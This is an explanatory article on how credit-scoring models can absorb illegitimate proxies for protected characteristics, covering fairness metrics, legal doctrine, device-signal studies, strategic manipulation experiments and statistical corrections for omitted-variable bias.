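# Alternative-Data Credit Scoring and What It Teaches About Models That Learn Illegitimate Proxies

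## How a lender scores applicants, and what makes a proxy illegitimate

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. American retailers and finance companies began using it in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks and card issuers were using it too. A conventional score is based on the credit file, the record of loans, bills and overdue payments that credit-reporting agencies keep on borrowers. Some lenders now add alternative data, which is information from outside that file, such as rent payments, bank account transactions, the college an applicant attended, or the phone they apply on.

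A model trained on such data gives weight to any variable that correlates with repayment. Some of these variables also carry information about protected characteristics, such as race, sex, national origin and age, which the law forbids lenders to base decisions on. A proxy is a variable, or a combination of variables, that can stand in for something else. Lenders, courts and statisticians agree that some proxies are illegitimate, but they disagree about which ones.

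AI researchers are interested in credit scoring because developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, also train on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and a model can learn to optimize the stand-in instead. Lending is a small, well-documented version of that problem, with decades of tests, disputes and remedies.

### From application to score

Suppose a 24-year-old applies online for a $12,000 loan. The lender will score her with a model it has already built from a sample of past borrowers. It recorded what it knew about each of them at one date, then noted who defaulted afterwards. The interval is usually 18 to 24 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The outcome the lender chooses to record, such as default within that period, is the model's target. Because most people repay their loans, builders over-sample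 borrowers who defaulted; a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 of them.

From the raw records the builder constructs variables, which the trade calls characteristics: the balance on a card divided by its limit, say, or the number of months since the oldest account opened. A credit file can yield hundreds. A conventional model keeps eight to fifteen, because many of them overlap and add little to one another. A logistic regression then gives each one a weight. It writes the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a sum,

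log(chance of repayment ÷ chance of default) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … ,

where the x's are the characteristics and the b's are the weights that best fit the past outcomes. If the applicant's sum comes to 2.2, her odds of repaying are about nine to one, which is a 10% chance of default. The builder checks the model on borrowers held out of the original sample and converts the result to a familiar scale, such as the 300 to 850 of FICO, the most widely used American score.

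The lender then sets a cutoff, or ties interest rates to bands of the score, based on how much risk it is willing to take, so one lender may refuse an applicant whom another accepts at a high rate. If the lender accepts an applicant, it observes whether she repays, and her record can enter the sample for the next model. Builders typically re-estimate the model every couple of years. The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

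Machine learning follows this sequence on a larger scale. Upstart, an American lending platform that opened in 2014 and uses education and employment data, has said that its model uses more than 1,500 variables. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) cites that figure. It is the first report by Relman Colfax, a law firm that Upstart and two advocacy groups appointed to examine the model. The training procedure for such a model learns from the data how the variables relate to one another and to default, so nobody has to specify those relationships in advance.

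Lenders want alternative data chiefly to score applicants whose credit files are thin or missing. People without a credit history have trouble borrowing, which makes it hard to build one. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, estimated that 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19 million had records too thin or too old for the common models to score. Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely than white or Asian Americans to be in these groups, so the new data could in principle narrow a racial gap. Upstart's own tests, which the bureau summarised in 2019 but did not replicate, showed its model approving 27% more applicants than a traditional one. Yet, as Relman Colfax point out, a model can approve more people in every group and still widen the gap between groups, if most of the new approvals go to groups that were already approved more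 often.

### Three ways to measure a scoring model

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so guessing gives 50%. For example, a model might assign default probabilities of 40% and 15% to two borrowers who later default, and 20%, 10% and 5% to three who repay. It correctly orders five of the six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, missing only the pair with the 15% defaulter and the 20% repayer. Its AUC is 5/6, or about 83%.

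If the lender halved all five probabilities, the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would badly underestimate its losses. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual default rates, overall or within a group. If a lender assigns 200 people a 10% chance of default and 20 of them default, the model is well calibrated overall. But if 100 of them are under 30, and 14 of those default compared with 6 of the other 100, the model understates the risk of the younger group and overstates that of the older one. The Federal Reserve found such gaps in real scores. Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, and Black borrowers, on average, repaid worse, though the data didn't include wealth or employment, which might have explained the difference.

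The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. A lender that approves 45 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants has an AIR of 45/60, or 0.75. For fully automated models, Relman Colfax compares the raw rates without matching applicants on their credit scores, because matching would assume that the score is justified and that no fairer one exists. Since the AIR doesn't measure repayment, a model can rank borrowers well and be well calibrated in every group, yet still have a low AIR.

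### Where a stand-in can enter

An illegitimate proxy can enter a model through the choice of target, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Lenders can't observe creditworthiness directly, so they use missed payments within a set period as the measure. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives an example from hiring. An employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late will mark down people who live far from the city centre. If people with an immigrant background more often live far out, they will be at a disadvantage however well they do the job.

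A single input can also be a proxy. An applicant who attended Wellesley, a women's college, is almost certainly a woman, and in a segregated city a zip code is a good predictor of race.

The hardest proxies to find exist only as combinations of inputs inside the model. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, observes that the language a family speaks at home is a much stronger sign of immigration once one knows the country. Speaking Portuguese at home suggests immigration in Luxembourg but not in Lisbon. A model limited to weighted sums may be unable to represent such a combination, but a more flexible model can form one even if nobody intended it. Upstart's monitor tested the model's inputs one at a time, and its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), concedes that this method could not show whether variables formed inside the model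 predicted protected characteristics.

People use the word "proxy" for two different things. Zip code is a proxy variable, which is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about something else. "Default within two years" is a proxy objective, which is a measurable goal that training optimises in place of what the designers want. Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar distinction in a 2022 lecture, which the Simons Foundation's *What Is a Proxy and Why Is It a Problem?* summarises. He added that in both cases it is surprisingly hard to say whether something is a proxy and whether anyone should worry.

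Proxy variables and proxy objectives are connected, however. A lender wants a model that predicts repayment on acceptable grounds, but training rewards only accurate prediction of the target, because nobody has written "acceptable grounds" into the formula. In the case of sex, for instance, that omission does no harm while the inputs contain no information about it. But an input may stand in for sex, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) suggests part-time work might in car insurance. If sex helps to predict the target, the model can then raise its measured accuracy by partly reconstructing sex from that input. The proxy variable thus lets the model do better on the proxy objective in a way the lender did not want.

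### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of lending discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means basing a decision on a protected characteristic or a close proxy for it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it for credit in general, and the Fair Housing Act forbids it for home loans. A lender can be liable without ill will, and a good business reason is generally no defence. Age is a partial exception, because federal rules let a statistically sound scoring system use it in restricted ways. Agencies and courts have never clearly defined "close proxy". Relman Colfax reports that the term is commonly understood to mean a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic, and gives language preference, which closely tracks national origin, as a likely example.

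Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face. Such a practice is unlawful if it harms a protected group more and is either unjustified or replaceable by something less harmful. The doctrine's standing in federal credit law has come under challenge since 2025, but the test itself has three settled steps:

1. Does the practice harm a protected group disproportionately? An AIR of 0.75 would suggest so.
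2. Does it serve a legitimate business need? Predicting default accurately would normally qualify.
3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), another model that serves the same need with smaller gaps between groups? If dropping one variable lifted the AIR to 0.85 and the model still predicted default about as well, the lender should make the change.

A model can fail the impact test without any close proxy, and a model with a close proxy raises a treatment problem even when approval rates are equal. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination there does not depend on intent. Weerts and colleagues cite *Dekker*, in which the EU court treated a decision based on pregnancy as one based on sex because the two are inextricably linked.

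### Length of credit history, a hard case

Pregnancy is an unusually clear-cut variable. Length of credit history is a better test of the competing definitions because it is respectable and useful but plainly tied to age. The FICO score's developer says it supplies about 15% of the score's predictive accuracy. The Federal Reserve found that measures such as the number of months since a person's oldest account opened were highly correlated with age.

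Federal Reserve staff also tested whether length of credit history served as a proxy for age in a scoring model. They matched the credit records of 301,536 people to demographic data from the Social Security Administration, built a model along industry lines, and then re-estimated it on a sample limited to a single age group. A characteristic that predicts default only because it signals age should have little weight among people of the same age. Length of history kept significant predictive power in this sample, so it was not only a proxy for age. But older people's scores rose under the re-estimated model, while those of the young and of recent immigrants fell, and the staff traced the change to this characteristic. Its partial role as a proxy for age had therefore slightly lowered the scores of the old and raised those of the young in the ordinary model, although one might expect a variable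 that rewards long histories to do the opposite. Avery, Brevoort and Canner reported the same limited effect by age in 2010, and none by race or sex.

One way to judge whether a variable is an illegitimate proxy is to examine where its predictive value comes from. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that promotes genetic testing for cancer risk among African Americans. Membership predicts claims because it signals genetic risk, and it would probably predict nothing after controlling for the genes. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic information. In their view it is not a proxy for race, even though Black customers bear the cost, because it would predict claims just as well after controlling for race.

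Whether length of credit history counts as a proxy for age depends on how the definition is worded. Prince and Schwarcz require that a practice be useful "at least in part" because of its link to the protected trait, and by that standard length of history looks like a proxy for age. It does not meet the stricter "solely or largely" standard for close proxies, since most of the evidence suggests that it predicts repayment independently of age. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, takes Prince and Schwarcz to mean the stricter standard and objects that it would excuse too much. Under that standard, a bank that unintentionally redlined a neighbourhood would not be using a proxy, because zip code predicts repayment partly through wealth and income and so would still predict something among people of one race.

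Under a broader definition, a variable is a proxy if it can reveal the trait, a property called proxy capacity. Length of history then counts as a proxy for age, but the definition also covers too much else. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not really using race. Capacity also varies with the population: a 50-year-old who immigrated last year may have the credit file of a 22-year-old. Both Tschantz and Weerts and colleagues therefore separate a variable's capacity to reveal a trait from a model's use of that capacity. Capacity is a good reason to investigate a variable, but it is weak grounds for condemning one. For example, Relman Colfax found that some of Upstart's inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but found no evidence that their value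 to the model came solely or largely from that.

Others consider a proxy illegitimate when there is no acceptable reason for using it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a method for finding where a model uses strong predictors of a protected class, and leaves it to a separate normative judgment which of those uses are inappropriate. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies* (2018) lets an auditor exempt an input whose use is justified. There is a decent case for exempting length of credit history, since it shows how much experience a person has had with credit. But that reason supports only the weight the variable would get when comparing people of the same age. The Federal Reserve noted that a lender could use weights estimated this way, which would remove the age effect and lose less accuracy than dropping the variable. However, the same correction lowers the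 scores of recent immigrants, who already repaid better than their scores implied, so a reason that answers an objection about age may not answer one about national origin.

Hellman thinks a better statistic cannot settle disputes like this. To call a variable a proxy, in the sense that matters, is to say that it should be treated as if it were the protected characteristic, and that depends on what discrimination is and why the characteristic is protected. If discriminating means taking a trait as one's reason for acting, then machine-learning models almost never do it by proxy. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1979, when it held that a hiring preference for veterans, 97.7% of whom were men, would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women. If it is enough that the trait causes the decision, many more variables could count as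 proxies. One version of this second view singles out correlations that past injustice produced. That would cover the correlation between zip code and race, but not the one between credit history and age, which exists mostly because older people have had more time to build a credit history.

Hellman is right that the choice is normative, but the Federal Reserve's exercise shows how much can be measured before anyone makes it. Re-estimating the model within an age group gives a fair idea of how much a variable's weight depends on age, but it can't settle how much dependence is too much. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, judges used to decide this for race, and the people who build and deploy the models now also decide it, largely by intuition, when they choose which inputs to keep.

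## What device and behavioural signals predict, and how borrowers can change them

Many variables in alternative data, such as the hour at which someone shops or whether they type their name with capital letters, are less obviously relevant to lending than length of credit history. Lenders adopted these signals because they predicted default in past data, often before anyone could say why. Such a correlation may last for years while borrowers have no reason to change their habits, and fail once they have one.

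### Ten signals at a German furniture seller

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop shipped the goods first and gave buyers 14 days to pay the invoice, so each purchase was in effect a short loan, averaging about €318. If a buyer ignored three reminders, the shop passed the claim to a debt collector, typically three and a half months after the order, and the researchers counted this as a default. Buyers with a credit bureau score made 254,819 of the purchases and defaulted on 0.94% of them, while buyers without a score defaulted on 2.5%.

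The shop also recorded ten signals that any website can collect at almost no cost. These are the default rates that Berg and colleagues found among buyers with a bureau score:

| Signal | Riskier value | Default rate | Safer value | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Mobile phone | 2.14% | Desktop | 0.74% |
| Operating system | Android | 1.79% | iOS | 1.07% |
| Email provider | Yahoo | 1.96% | T-Online | 0.51% |
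| Route to the site | Paid advertisement | 1.11% | Affiliate link, such as a price-comparison site | 0.64% |
| Time of purchase | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 1.97% | 6 p.m. to midnight | 0.85% |
| Buyer's name in email address | No | 1.24% | Yes | 0.82% |
| Number in email address | Yes | 1.41% | No | 0.84% |
| Name or address typed in lower case | Yes | 2.14% | No | 0.84% |
| Error in typing the email address | Yes | 5.09% | No | 0.88% |
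| "Do not track" setting | Off | 0.94% | On | 0.88% |

Only the last of these differences is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in default rates between Android and iOS users was as large as that between buyers with a median credit bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. Buyers with their own name in their email address defaulted about a third less often than other buyers. Those who came from a price-comparison site or similar link defaulted about 40% less often than those who clicked on an advertisement.

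The signals overlap little, so they predict default better together than alone. Mac users with an email address at T-Online, a German internet provider with affluent customers, had a default rate of 0.36%. The rate for Android users with a Yahoo address was 4.30%, well above the 2.69% for the tenth of buyers with the worst bureau scores.

A logistic regression on the ten signals had an AUC of 69.6%, compared with 68.3% for the bureau score alone and 73.6% for the two together. On purchases not used to fit the models, the signals had an AUC of 68.8% and the score 68.1%, so it is safer to say that the signals matched the score than that they beat it. The combined figure matters more to a lender. The correlation between the two predictions was only about 10%, which means that the signals mostly added information the bureau didn't have. They also worked for buyers without a bureau score, with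 an AUC of 72.2%, or 68.4% on purchases outside the fitting sample.

### Which signals have an explanation

Berg and colleagues link some of the signals to income. An iPhone costs more than most Android phones, and earlier research on Americans found that owning an Apple device was one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. T-Online sells its email addresses in a relatively expensive package, whereas Yahoo and Hotmail are free. They suggest that other signals reflect character. People who click on advertisements or shop at 3 a.m. may be more impulsive, and people who put their name in their email address may care more about their reputation. Similarly, firms named after their owners tend to perform better.

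These guesses are plausible, but the researchers had no data on buyers' incomes and so could not test them. Income also does not explain everything in their regression. With the other signals held constant, buyers on Android phones had 2.9 times the odds of default of buyers on Windows desktops, which fits the income explanation. But buyers on iPhones had twice the odds of the desktop buyers, and it is hard to believe that iPhone owners were poorer.

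To estimate roughly how much of the predictive power income could explain, the researchers divided the signals by whether changing them costs money. Together, device, operating system and the choice between a paid and a free email provider had an AUC of 61.0%. The remaining signals, which have no obvious link to income, had an AUC of 67.4%. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the second group being larger, but most of the predictive power still came from signals whose connection to repayment can only be guessed at.

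The researchers checked age, sex and region directly by adding them to the regression, along with the type of item, order size and month. The weights on the signals barely moved. They single out T-Online, whose customers are older as well as richer, and whose weight shrank from −0.35 to −0.27. By the "solely or largely" standard, none of the ten signals looks like a close proxy for age, sex or region.

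Some of these signals are weak proxies for age. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association with age was 0.16 for email provider and 0.12 for device. The conventional bureau score had an association of 0.20, higher than any of the device and behavioural signals. The controls did not include ethnicity or national origin, and testing one signal against one trait at a time cannot rule out that several signals together identify a group.

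### Who gained and who lost credit

The shop began using the signals on 19 October 2015, and Berg and colleagues compared the six weeks before with the six weeks after. For most orders between €100 and €1,100, the shop had accepted nearly everyone before it introduced the bureau score and the signals on the same day, so their effects can't be separated. The effect of the signals alone can be seen mainly in orders above €1,100, where the shop already used the score and added only the signals. It offered an invoice to 39.0% of these applicants before the change and 40.1% afterwards, yet their default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%. There was no such fall in the same weeks a year later.

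About as many people got credit as before, but they were not all the same people. Some applicants with low bureau scores and good signals now qualified, and some with middling scores and poor signals no longer did. Overall, the share of applicants offered credit fell from 31.6% to 27.5% in the lowest third by bureau score and rose from 85.2% to 87.7% in the middle third.

The shop had been judging applicants without a score by the average creditworthiness of their neighbourhood, which, like a zip code, can be a proxy for a protected trait such as race. After it added the signals, it still accepted only about 10% of these applicants, but their default rate fell from 11.65% to 6.44%. The shop told the researchers that it could not have sustained the old default rate, so without the signals it might have stopped offering these people credit. The published results are broken down by credit score,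 so they don't show whether any protected group gained or lost.

### Why a fitting procedure keeps whatever predicts

None of the explanations about income or character played any part in producing the weights. A logistic regression can start with every weight at zero and move each one in whatever direction brings the predictions closer to the recorded outcomes. For the weight on signal j, that direction is the sign of

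Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ .

Here yᵢ is 1 if buyer i repaid and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the model's current estimate of the chance that buyer i repays, xᵢⱼ is that buyer's value for the signal, and the sum runs over all buyers.

Lower-case typing, for example, has a value of 1 for the 19,250 purchases where the buyer used no capitals and 0 for the others. A model that gives everyone the average default rate of 0.94% predicts about 181 defaults among those 19,250 purchases, but there were about 412. The sum is therefore about −231, so the procedure lowers the weight. It keeps adjusting the weight until the predicted number of defaults among lower-case typists equals the actual number.

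The formula uses only the outcome, the prediction and the signal, so the weight would be the same whether lower-case typists default more often because of carelessness, poverty, fraud or a protected characteristic that the lender had deleted from the data. Fraud was a plausible cause here, since fraudsters create email addresses in bulk, but excluding the fraudulent orders lowered the signals' AUC only from 69.6% to 69.1%.

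Many lenders add a penalty on large weights to stop the model from fitting noise. One common version, the lasso, sets weak weights to exactly zero, which drops those variables. It selects variables only by how useful they are for prediction, whether or not there is a good reason behind the correlation. A lender that wants reasons to count has to impose them separately, for instance by barring a variable or changing what the procedure minimises.

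The same procedure works on phone records. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, matched a South American telecom's call records to its customers' credit repayment. The fifth of customers with the highest predicted risk were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth with the lowest. Among people with thin credit files, the phone model outperformed models built on credit bureau data, even on data from a different period. It did about as well for people with no credit history, which matters in countries where many households have a phone but no credit file. However, this evidence comes from one company's customers.

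### When the scored behaviour is cheap to change

The German signals remained predictive over the sample period. Weights that Berg and colleagues fitted to the first five months predicted defaults in the last five with an AUC of 69.2%, so there was little sign of buyers learning to game them. But buyers had little reason to try, because the sums were small and few people would guess that a furniture shop uses their capital letters to assess credit risk.

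Publicity could change that. In 2018 the British car insurer Admiral admitted to charging Hotmail users more, and anyone who heard about it could open a different email account in a few minutes. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, a 2018 working paper version of their study, Berg, Burg and colleagues pointed out that some signals cost money to change, such as the device, while others require a change of habit, such as impulse shopping or careless typing. They worried less about lenders' losses than about customers, who might start managing their everyday online behaviour with a credit score in mind.

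Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, that historical economic patterns can shift when the policy built on them changes. A proxy used in credit scoring can therefore fail simply because the lender has started to use it, even if it has no connection to any protected characteristic.

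This example uses the model of borrowers' behaviour from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). Suppose a lender finds that the number of phone calls people make each week perfectly predicts the right credit limit. A shopkeeper who makes 40 calls should get $40, and a student who makes 20 should get $20. The lender announces that it will offer $1 of credit per weekly call.

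Each borrower now weighs extra credit against the nuisance of extra calls. Suppose the borrower values each dollar of credit at one dollar and would give up ½cd² dollars to avoid making d extra calls, where c is higher for people who find calling more of a burden. If each extra call brings β dollars of credit, the borrower's net gain is βd − ½cd², which is greatest when d = β/c.

If c were 0.1 for both, each would make 10 extra calls, and the lender could restore the right limits by subtracting $10 from everyone. The signal becomes less informative when c differs between borrowers. If the busy shopkeeper has a c of 0.2, he adds 5 calls, while the student, who has free evenings and a c of 0.04, adds 25. Both now make 45 calls a week, so the lender can't use call counts to tell them apart.

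Lenders usually respond to this by keeping the rule secret and retraining the model periodically. In the example, the new data would show no relationship between calls and the right limit, so the retrained model would stop using calls. Borrowers would then go back to their old habits, calls would become informative again, and the next model would use them again.

A lender that anticipated the reaction would choose a smaller weight from the start. At β dollars per call, the two limits differ by 20β(1 − β) dollars, which is largest when β is one half. The gap is then $5, which is less than the $20 the lender wanted but better than no gap. The lender could recover some of the remaining difference by adding a second signal that is harder to change.

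Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three behaviours, chosen to show how badly the standard approach can fail. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody manipulated their behaviour and 3,961 when people did. Retraining on all the data so far cut the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, and after a thousand rounds to 1.96. When each round used only the latest data, the weights swung between high and low and never settled. A rule that allowed for how hard each behaviour is to change had an error of 1.94 from the start. When nobody manipulated their behaviour, though, that rule's error was 9.2, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary regression.

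### A field experiment in Kenya

The three economists also tried their method on real people in Kenya, where, by one 2018 estimate, 27% of adults had an outstanding digital loan, and lenders often scored applicants on their phone use. With the Busara Center, a behavioural research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app on their phones. The app recorded when people called or texted, which apps they used and where they were, but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app paid small weekly rewards instead.

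The experiment had three parts. In some weeks participants had no incentive to change anything, so the researchers could record their ordinary behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text sent in the evening. These weeks were used to measure c from the example above. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives c as 0.035 US cents for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. By the formula d = β/c, a payment of one cent per action would produce roughly 29 extra texts a week but only two extra outgoing calls. In the 2020 analysis, the person at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as the person at the 10th, and differences like this made the student and the shopkeeper indistinguishable.

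In the last part, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to classify them as a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard lasso rule or a robust rule, which took the measured costs into account. They also randomized whether participants learned only what the app was trying to guess or saw the whole formula, with sliders for working out what they would earn.

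The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule added 0.54 cents per call but subtracted only 0.11 cents per text, because people can easily change how many texts they send. Participants who did not see the formula tended to guess wrong about how high earners use their phones, making fewer calls and sending more texts. Those who saw it made more calls and sent fewer texts. Björkegren and colleagues could not estimate either response precisely.

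In the latest figures, from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), disclosing the formula worsened the standard rule's performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule's by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points) across the outcomes tested. In the 2020 version, the robust rule did no worse than the standard one when both were secret.

This is good evidence that people respond to a scoring rule once they understand it, and that a designer can plan for the response, but it is weaker evidence about credit. In the 2020 version, phone use barely predicted income. A rule with three variables explained 1.8% of the variation in income and 0.4% of the variation in scores on an intelligence test but, unsurprisingly, 62% of the variation in overall phone activity. For income, the typical error before any manipulation was $3.55, more than the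 average payout of $3.30. The comparison of disclosed rules in that version is based on 252 weeks of individual behaviour under the standard rule and 216 under the robust one. All the rules were short weighted sums, far simpler than a lender's model with hundreds of variables.

The results still bear on lenders' common argument that they must keep their models secret to stop applicants from gaming them. European data protection law requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and a lender could use this method to estimate how much disclosure would increase its model's error before disclosing anything. The estimates were low, however. In the 2020 version, the model predicted that moving from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one would add at most 15 cents to the average error, but the increase in the experiment was up to 31 cents.

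Few lenders could run an experiment like this for every variable, so the researchers also tried asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. According to the 2026 appendix, the survey gave badly wrong estimates of how hard behaviours are to change, putting texts and calls much closer together than they really were. But an income rule built on the survey had a predicted error of $3.64 when disclosed, compared with $3.59 for the rule built on the experiment and $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, all three rules had nearly the same predicted error. A rough idea of which behaviours are easy to change may therefore be enough in some cases, though the researchers calculated these errors from their model and did not test the survey-based rules on participants.

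The discussion so far assumes that changing a behaviour doesn't change the borrower's creditworthiness, but sometimes it does. A borrower who pays down a card balance to raise her score also becomes a better risk, and a lender should welcome that. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, model people who can put effort into either real improvement or gaming, and work out when an evaluation rule can steer them towards improvement. Lenders can't always easily tell the two apart. In a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. Some of them may have formed a habit of saving, while others may have kept money in the account only until the loan came through.

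## Why deleting a protected characteristic leaves its influence in the model

A lender that doesn't want to decide on race or sex will usually start with a blind model, one that does not receive the protected characteristic as an input. American credit law pushes lenders to do this, and other fields mostly do the same by choice. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) surveyed eight tools that American police, courts and parole boards use to predict crime or missed court dates, and none used race. But a blind model can still carry the influence of the deleted characteristic, and in a simple model it is possible to calculate how much.

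### How one weight absorbs another

Suppose default depends on an input X and on a protected group Z, where Z is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else:

default = a + bX + cZ

Here b is the effect of X among people of the same group, and c is the difference between the groups among people with the same X. Now the lender deletes Z. If X and Z are related, the straight line that best predicts Z from X is

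Z = e + dX

where d is the slope. People's actual values of Z scatter around this line, but the scatter has no correlation with X. Putting the second equation into the first gives

default = (a + ce) + (b + cd)X

A regression without Z therefore gives X a weight of b + cd. Statisticians call the extra cd omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if group membership doesn't help predict default once X is known (c = 0), or if X is uncorrelated with the group (d = 0). Yang and Dobbie point out that this result is mechanical and holds whether or not X or Z causes anyone to default. It also applies outside lending, so developers who delete an unwanted variable from a general-purpose model's training data face the same problem.

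For example, let X be 1 for applicants who use a certain type of phone, and let the true relationship be

default = 0.04 + 0.01X + 0.05Z

Of 1,000 applicants, 500 have the phone. The protected group makes up 60% of these 500 and 20% of the other 500, so d is 0.4. Among applicants with the phone, the 300 group members default at a rate of 10% and the other 200 at 5%, for 40 defaults, or 8%. Among those without it, the 100 group members default at 9% and the other 400 at 4%, for 25 defaults, or 5%. The blind model is fitted only to the 8% and 5% rates, so its weight on the phone is 0.03. Of that, 0.01 is the phone's own contribution and 0.02 comes from its correlation with group membership.

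Because the phone partly stands in for group membership, the model predicts a higher default rate for everyone who has it, whatever group they belong to. It predicts 8% for the 200 phone users outside the group, who default at 5%. It predicts 5% for the 100 group members without the phone, who default at 9%.

The part of a variable's weight that comes from the deleted characteristic can also have the opposite sign to the rest and partly cancel it. This is probably why the ordinary model in the Federal Reserve's test gave long credit histories too little weight.

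### Fitting with the group and scoring without it

One response is to also delete every input that correlates with the protected characteristic. The US Parole Commission dropped education, employment and some other inputs from its risk score because they were "heavily correlated with race", but it kept criminal history, which is probably correlated with race too. Yang and Dobbie think a lender or court that applied the principle consistently would have almost nothing left to predict with. Deleting every correlated input would also remove the 0.01 in the example, which is information about risk unrelated to the group.

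Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed keeping the inputs and removing only the borrowed part. Their method has two steps:

1. Fit the model with Z included, so that the regression assigns the group's effect to Z and leaves each other input with its own weight.
2. When scoring applicants, ignore each person's actual Z and give everyone the population average.

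In the example, the fit recovers the original weights, and the average of Z is 0.4. The predictions are then 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 6% for applicants without the phone and 7% for those with it, instead of 5% and 8%. Pope and Sydnor demonstrated the method on data from an American programme that predicts which newly unemployed people need help finding work. The method removed the proxy effects and preserved accuracy better than dropping the contentious variables did.

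With only one input, the correction changes the predicted risks but not the order of applicants, so a lender that approved the safest half would approve the same people. With several inputs, the order can change. Suppose a recent missed payment adds 0.02 to the risk of default and is uncorrelated with both the phone and the group. The blind model ranks someone with the phone and no missed payment as riskier than someone with a different phone and a missed payment, because it adds 0.03 for the phone. The corrected model reverses that order because it adds less than 0.02 for the phone.

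For race, Yang and Dobbie suggest a variant that fits the model on white people only and then applies it to everyone. The Federal Reserve's re-estimation within one age group works on the same principle. In the example, fitting on people outside the group gives the phone its proper weight of 0.01, but predicts an average default rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 6.5%, so a lender would have to add two percentage points to every prediction. The variant has an advantage when an input is less reliable for one group. If biased policing has inflated the criminal records of Black defendants, a model fitted on white defendants learns the weight for criminal history from more accurate records. But it then applies that weight to the inflated records, and Yang and Dobbie know of no systematic way to correct those.

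Both methods require knowing who belongs to the group. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so they would have to estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in these estimates weaken the correction. If 10% of the group labels in the example were wrong at random, the phone's fitted weight would be about 0.018, and roughly two fifths of the borrowed part would remain.

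### The cost in calibration

The correction makes the predictions less accurate for each group. This table follows the 1,000 applicants through both models:

| Applicants | Number | Actual default rate | Blind model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group members with the phone | 300 | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Group members without it | 100 | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| Others with the phone | 200 | 5% | 8% | 7% |
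| Others without it | 400 | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| All group members | 400 | 9.75% | 7.25% | 6.75% |
| All others | 600 | 4.33% | 6.00% | 6.33% |

The blind model understates the group's risk by 2.5 percentage points and overstates everyone else's by 1.67. In the corrected model, these errors grow to 3 points and 2 points, because the phone carried some information about the group's higher default rate and the correction removes it.

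The corrected model is also miscalibrated for phone users as a whole, who default at 8% when it predicts 7%. A lender that used it to set interest rates would undercharge them and overcharge everyone else. The blind model is calibrated for people with and without the phone, and its miscalibration shows up only when someone compares the groups. Auditors found a fintech lender's blind model miscalibrated by making that comparison. A model that used Z directly would be calibrated in every row of the table, but the lender would have to openly charge group members more.

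A lender therefore can't justify the correction on accuracy alone. The better argument is that discrimination law already requires lenders to give up some accuracy by not using race, and that they shouldn't recover part of it by using data about an applicant's phone as a proxy for race.

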